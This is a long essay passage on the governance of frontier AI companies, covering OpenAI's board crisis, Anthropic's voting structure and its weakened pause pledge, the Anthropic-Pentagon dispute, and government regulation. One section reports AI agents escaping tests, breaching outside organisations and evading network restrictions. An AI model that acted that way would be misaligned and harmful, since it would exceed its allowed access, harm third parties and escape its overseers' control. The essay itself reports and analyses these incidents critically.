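Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used a cleaner source of random variation in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. In autocracies, especially those without parties or a legislature, growth changed more than chance would explain. They found no such effect in democracies. Overall, a leader one standard deviation better raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The sample is small, and the method can't be used to determine whether autocrats are worse on average. The results do suggest that autocrats' effects on growth vary more than those of democratic leaders,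 so a country that gives one person unchecked power might get an excellent ruler or a terrible one.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He relied on historical comparison instead of statistics. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed perhaps three million people, and India has had no comparable famine since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. Sen attributes the difference to elections and a free press, which give a government a political incentive to prevent famine and keep it informed. Chinese officials had inflated their harvest reports so much that the leadership believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

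Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. The claim therefore depends partly on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Sen himself pointed out a more serious limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China. India's rate was so much higher that its extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine about every eight years. India's democracy prevented famine but allowed these deaths to continue. A comparison of average death rates in years without famine would have favoured China and left out the deaths from its famine.

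For a catastrophe that has never happened, the averages are even less useful. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 44 percent chance of going 81 years without one, and about a 63 percent chance of one in the next hundred years. The peaceful record is therefore not enough to tell whether the guardians were careful or lucky. Researchers learn more from near misses, which a count of wars leaves out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Dahl's examples of the missing power supply and the case that no president could open are the same kind of evidence, and officials could act on them without waiting for a war.

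## How AI companies have governed themselves

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, have worked mostly under rules they wrote for themselves, whereas central bankers and atomic energy commissioners worked under laws that politicians had written and could change. The companies' founders have often explained why the work should be in their hands, and a decade of their companies' conduct can now be compared with their reasons.

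### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public nine years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the laboratory they founded with others in December 2015. The public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), argued more gently that once human-level AI was within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

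OpenAI's founders did not entirely trust one another with the technology. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned Elon Musk by email that the structure Musk wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" of it. The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified, and as far as outsiders know it has never used the clause.

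Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers less focused on safety. Its stock market prospectus states the second premise of the safest-hands argument when it describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

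The argument depends on the claim that AI is "coming regardless". No start-up could have stopped AI in 2021 by staying out, so the claim was probably true for any one company, but it is less obviously true of all the companies together. Each new company also makes the claim more true for the next one. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk and Sutskever later started their own AI companies. Each of them added money, talent and another competitor for the others to worry about.

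Nobody, including the companies, knows the real probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows when joining the race does harm. Suppose a careless company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence first, and a careful one would have a 10 percent chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But its entry may also make both companies rush. If rushing raises each company's risk by more than a third, the overall risk rises above 20 percent, and the careful company would have done more good by staying out.

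Anthropic's history can support either side. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the AI race sped up anyway, which suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. But Anthropic's restraint about speed didn't last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

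Some of Anthropic's own researchers doubt its bet on staying at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. Someone could accept all of this and still think Anthropic should stay at the frontier, but only if its rivals would be considerably worse.

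Governments use the same premise. That same week, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A company can point to its competitors and a country to its enemies, and each may be right about what it could achieve alone. This is a reason to seek an agreement, but it isn't evidence that whoever makes the argument is careful.

### The week OpenAI's board used its power

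OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission, not the investors. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 why people should trust him, he answered that they shouldn't. He said that no one person should have that trust, that he had no shares with extra votes and didn't want any, and that "the board can fire me".

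On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Ilya Sutskever, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board.

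Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, and thought Altman's conduct had not required dismissal.

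The board formally had final authority over OpenAI, but it could not use that authority in practice because the employees could leave for Microsoft. Altman's defenders reasonably argue that the people who worked with him overwhelmingly wanted him back, and that directors who refuse to explain firing a chief executive are not very accountable themselves. But the employees were not neutral either, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. A company's internal checks are hard to rely on if using them would lead most of its staff to leave.

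In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the non-profit's control of the business with shares in it. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had the power to challenge the plan. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. The arrangement it completed that October removed the caps on profit and gave the OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and the directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

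When this structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The non-profit kept what control it has because two elected officials could have gone to court.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders built their own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, divides the votes like this:

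| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class A | The public, investors and the founders | One vote per share, 49.9 percent in all |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
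| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic's trust picks four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly and would have to choose directors willing to dismiss him. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

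The founders decide by majority how to use their single share. Each has one vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

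Four of the five trustees' seats were filled in October, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be less of a weakness than he suggests, because the board can ask specialists about safety, and the trustees most need the will to say no to people they like. The way they get their seats is more troubling, and it resembles the practice of Plato's guardians, who chose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trustees also elect their successors and that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

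Loops found another gap in the arrangement before the flotation. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for some months, including the summer in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers.

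Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust stays independent only as long as the staff want it to. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the directors who were supposed to control him, and Anthropic's employees could do the same.

The founders defend this arrangement by arguing that ordinary shareholders would push for profit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the setup may lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. But shareholders don't always want less safety than managers do. The Straits Times cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children after years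 of resisting investors who had raised the issue at its annual meetings.

In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist complains that shareholders must have faith that seven people will always do right by humanity. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its investors' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue directors who neglect that balance, so people who own no shares need even more faith. Someone harmed by Claude could sue over the harm, but not over the company's failure to keep to its purpose.

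### The pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. No frontier company had made such a concrete promise before, and Anthropic's rivals later published frameworks of their own.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

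This follows from the premise that AI is coming regardless. If a less careful company is right behind, a pause lets it take the lead and makes nobody safer. But companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the promise would matter most. Anthropic also rewrote the policy by itself, which showed outsiders that the pledge they had treated as a constraint was a statement of what the company intended at the time.

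Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the IPO. He wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The statement, printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, makes no exception for a close competitor. Yet Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, filed three weeks earlier, to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two positions could be compatible if Anthropic means that it will hold back a particular unsafe model but won't otherwise fall behind, though it has not said how it would distinguish these cases.

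Anthropic's financial commitments make a pause in training harder. It could probably afford to pause for a year, but perhaps not for several. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is about four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the flotation brought in more, and it could keep selling existing models while it stopped training new ones.

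### Escaped agents and the summer's pauses

The third premise of the safest-hands argument is that those who hold a power will notice and correct their own mistakes. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into other organisations' systems. The order in which people found out is evidence about whether the premise holds.

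Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Altman has called the episode OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood published their own accounts.

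Anthropic was more forthcoming but slower. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, some of them as far back as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic noticed the breaches late or noticed them early and delayed disclosure. It announced a fourth case in September. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

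Defenders of the companies can point to what happened next:

- OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.
- After another agent slipped past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards.
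- OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions cost money in the middle of a race, so they are evidence against the cynical view that no AI company will ever stop. They are also evidence against the title of the newsletter Transformer's article on Anthropic's February change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it.

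The pauses also differed from the one biologists agreed to in 1974 because they came after the damage. OpenAI decided how long to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. That may have been safe, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for most of it, much as Americans once took the Atomic Energy Commission's word on reactors.

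Embedded evaluators might change this. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised to match that, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could have told the public about April's breaches that month if the company had agreed to let her. If she can't publish without permission, or if the company can end her contract when it dislikes her findings, her work will inform the company without making it accountable to anyone.

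The companies' conduct outside the laboratory is mixed. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Both positions can be sincere, since a company may prefer one national law to many state ones. But OpenAI opposed audits that would have bound it when the national law it wanted did not exist. OpenAI also said it was writing a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue", OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios. He said that other companies didn't have one either.

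### "Honestly, no one"

AI executives rarely claim a right to the power they have. In an interview broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper told Amodei that nobody had voted for such a huge change to society. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Altman. "No one", Amodei answered, "honestly, no one". A clip circulated again a year later, and Townhall (2026), a conservative American outlet, discussed it as if it were new.

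In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei went further and listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He noted that they control the data centres, know the models best and have daily contact with enormous numbers of users, and he said their governance deserves scrutiny. An executive who says this has given up the fourth premise of the safest-hands argument, that the safest holder of a power has a right to it free of outside control. The executive can still argue that the companies should be subject to public control, but not yet, or not by any public body that exists.

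His answers in 2026 fit that description. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't allow it today "because the legislative process is so slow". In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used. When CBS's Jo Ling Kent asked him that month whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would to "the right combination of governments". When she asked whether he was willing to hand over the company, he narrowed his answer to joint oversight, which he expects to take years.

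Obsolete, which reproduces these exchanges, objects that joint governance could come too late. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as next year. If the technology takes one year and joint governance takes several, the companies will be in charge when the technology arrives. Obsolete asks what people would think of an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use.

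The comparison is a little unfair. Amodei's worry that one government could abuse the technology is reasonable, particularly from the head of a company that had spent part of the year in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Giving control of it to whoever governs in Washington would not obviously make it safer. But the worry supports weaker steps that need no world government, such as a legal duty to report incidents or a regulator able to stop a training run. It also gives Amodei a reason to want more time, and he does. He wrote in the essay that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That time could also be used to build the institutions he says are missing.

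### Customers and competitors as a check

Townhall replies to Cooper that nobody elected Amodei or Altman and nobody should have. It argues that an economy depends on wise decisions, and that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it wise. Voters fear change and can't imagine what doesn't exist yet, so a society that voted on every invention would soon stop inventing. Businesses can't see the future either, but a company that guesses wrong loses its customers to one that guessed better. On this view, people vote for AI whenever they use it, and competition protects them from corporate tyranny as elections protect them from political tyranny.

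This argument has considerable merit. Few people want a referendum on each new model, and people's choices often reveal more than their answers to a pollster. Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to models that users disliked and to the way one of them retained customers' data. Those customers got the company's attention without going to a regulator.

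However, they were mostly reacting to the product. Both companies had escapes in the same quarter, and by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. One quarter proves little, and Anthropic may also have lost some business because of its own breaches. But the result fits what an economist would expect. A customer compares what a model does for her with what she pays for it, and what she pays doesn't reflect a small risk the model creates for everybody else. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by declining to buy from OpenAI.

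The market also punishes companies for bad risks only after they go wrong. This works for a dull chatbot and fairly well for a data leak, but not for a disaster that no customers survive. Anthropic's prospectus lists risks on that scale, yet investors pushed its shares up by more than a third on the first day.

Competition may even be part of the danger. Executives and researchers at these companies say they can't safely slow down alone, and Anthropic gave competition from rivals as its reason for weakening its pause pledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Anthropic gave its founders 50.1 percent of the vote so that they could defy the market when they thought it was wrong, which suggests that the company didn't consider the market a sufficient check.

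Townhall doesn't leave everything to the market. It expects a government to regulate the effects of what the companies build, and it reserves for democracy the question of "who holds power and how far that power reaches". That leaves the market a great deal to decide about most products, but much less about a technology that its own makers think could be used to take over a country.

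## How governments have used their authority over AI

Governments have powers over AI companies that no shareholder or trustee has, such as banning a product, demanding documents and frightening off customers. In February 2026 the American government used some of these powers against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Both sides said they were defending democracy, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government broke the law.

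### A contract with two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

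In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email from December to March. After the emails became public, Constantin (2026) concluded in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* that the fight was over who decides how the military uses AI, not over access to Claude. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

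Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

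Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

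### Two appeals to democracy

Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anderson Cooper had raised much the same objection when he asked Amodei who elected him. Soldiers in a democracy obey elected civilians, and a supplier that can choose which of their missions to support gains some power that no voter gave it. Amodei accepted the principle, writing in his public refusal that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

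Another argument is practical and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Trump. A commander needs to know before an operation that the equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception. In remarks to CNBC quoted by Gold and Cole (2026) in *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*, he also objected to a supplier's "different policy preference that is baked into the model". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. This worry grows as the government comes to depend more on a supplier. A government can easily replace a bootmaker who objects to a war, but it would have to bargain with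 a company that owned the only AI system able to protect the power grid.

The opposing argument is that a government is not the same as the people. Americans choose a president every four years on dozens of issues at once, and a vote for Trump in 2024 was hardly a vote on how the Pentagon should use Claude. A promise to stay within the law also protects people only where the law has kept up with technology. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts reading such data themselves could follow only a few people, but AI could compile a file on everyone. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Until legislators update the law, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits on such uses of AI.

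Anthropic's refusal was less powerful than both arguments imply. The company declined to supply a service and offered to leave, but it didn't prevent the military from doing either of the things it objected to. The government kept final authority, because it could buy from a rival or ask Congress for a new law. Because a rival was easy to find, the refusal also did very little to protect citizens. Only a company that is hard to replace could threaten democratic control of the military or do much to protect the public from the military.

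Another company might refuse things that people who approve of Anthropic's two exceptions would want it to do. An executive could decide that his model won't help tax inspectors, or won't help a government he voted against, and voters could not remove him for it. A company's refusal is easiest to defend when the company makes it openly, leaves the government free to use another supplier, and accepts that a legislature can settle the matter.

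### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. It does not allow the defence secretary to bar contractors from unrelated dealings with a company.

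The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, written three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to Lin's order, Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government then stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future model might contain changes too subtle for tests to find, but it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other company's. Officials had also been discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model since April, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

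Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, explains how the majority reconciled this with Lin's ruling. The law in the Washington case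 applies to "any person" who may manipulate how a product works, whatever their motive. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which Judge Gregory Katsas considers manipulation even if the company's intentions are noble.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

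The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still bars the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

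Anthropic's argument seems strong to the extent that almost all software has limits on what it will do. The majority is right that a soldier whose equipment stops working won't care about the maker's motives, but the Pentagon could have dealt with that by cancelling the contract. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly found real concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product but serious legal problems with Trump and Hegseth's response.

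Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Judges apply existing law, and Congress would have to pass any new laws on these questions.

The dispute gives supporters of democratic control some reason to trust the checks on government, but much less reason to trust the officials who used its power. Hegseth announced the penalty before his department had written the justification, which contained a basic mistake about the technology that Anthropic could have corrected if asked. A judge stopped the measures within a month, and the lawsuit made the emails public. Outsiders would struggle to learn as much about a decision inside an AI company without suing.

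### A voluntary accord and binding laws

In September 2026 Trump rejected guardrails for AI and wrote that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). This is the safest-hands argument made by an elected leader. His election gives him a legitimacy that no AI executive has, but it doesn't make his judgment reliable. Relying on the president as the only guardrail also leaves the country with none if the next president is weak or foolish, which is why Popper's advice to plan for bad rulers applies to elected ones too.

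On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord did get rivals to accept the same terms quickly, which Congress had not managed, and legislators could later make them law. Until they do, a company that ignores the accord risks little beyond embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

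Displeasing the president can harm a company, however. In June the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models because users might get around their safety limits, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later after the two sides agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Anthropic signed the accord four days after the appeals court upheld its blacklisting. A company in that position may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Enforceable rules with published criteria and a right of appeal would bind the companies more tightly and make it harder for a president to favour the ones he likes.

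The European Union has rules of that kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker than the European law but still gives a public official something to enforce:

| | White House accord | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
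|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody | European Commission | State attorney general |
| Strongest sanction | None | Withdrawal from the European market; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

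A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, large enough to affect its decisions. California's maximum fine for one violation is about a thousandth of one percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. California's law may still do some good by making companies report, usually within 15 days, accidents they would rather keep quiet, and by protecting employees who warn about serious dangers.

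The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them. Voters don't choose its officials directly, but the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. It can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't send inspectors to stop a training run in San Francisco. In July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of democratic control can see the delay as a legislature correcting an unrealistic timetable, while critics can see it as giving in to industry. The delay alone doesn't show which view is right.

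Illinois and California have also turned to outside audits, which could give the public a more reliable account of a company's safety than the company's own. Their reliability depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. An AI auditor that wants its contract renewed has a similar reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all the companies. The regulator would also need the power to act on a bad report.

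### Regulators who depend on the companies

Even a binding law can end up serving the companies it was meant to control. The American economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can produce rules too weak to restrain companies, or rules so strict that only established companies can afford to comply.

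Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers think about, as a route to regulatory capture. Thirteen named lobbying and other advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. These interviews are evidence of what informed people worry about, but they don't measure how often capture happens.

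Control of information may be the hardest problem to fix. Some critics go further and call democratic oversight of AI an illusion, because officials depend on the companies for the technology, the people who understand it and most of the evidence about its dangers. The Pentagon dispute gives them some support, because the richest military in the world misjudged what a supplier could do to a model already running on military systems. Boise State Public Radio reported that government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If that is true, the Pentagon doesn't fully control the models it buys from any company, including those that accept all lawful uses.

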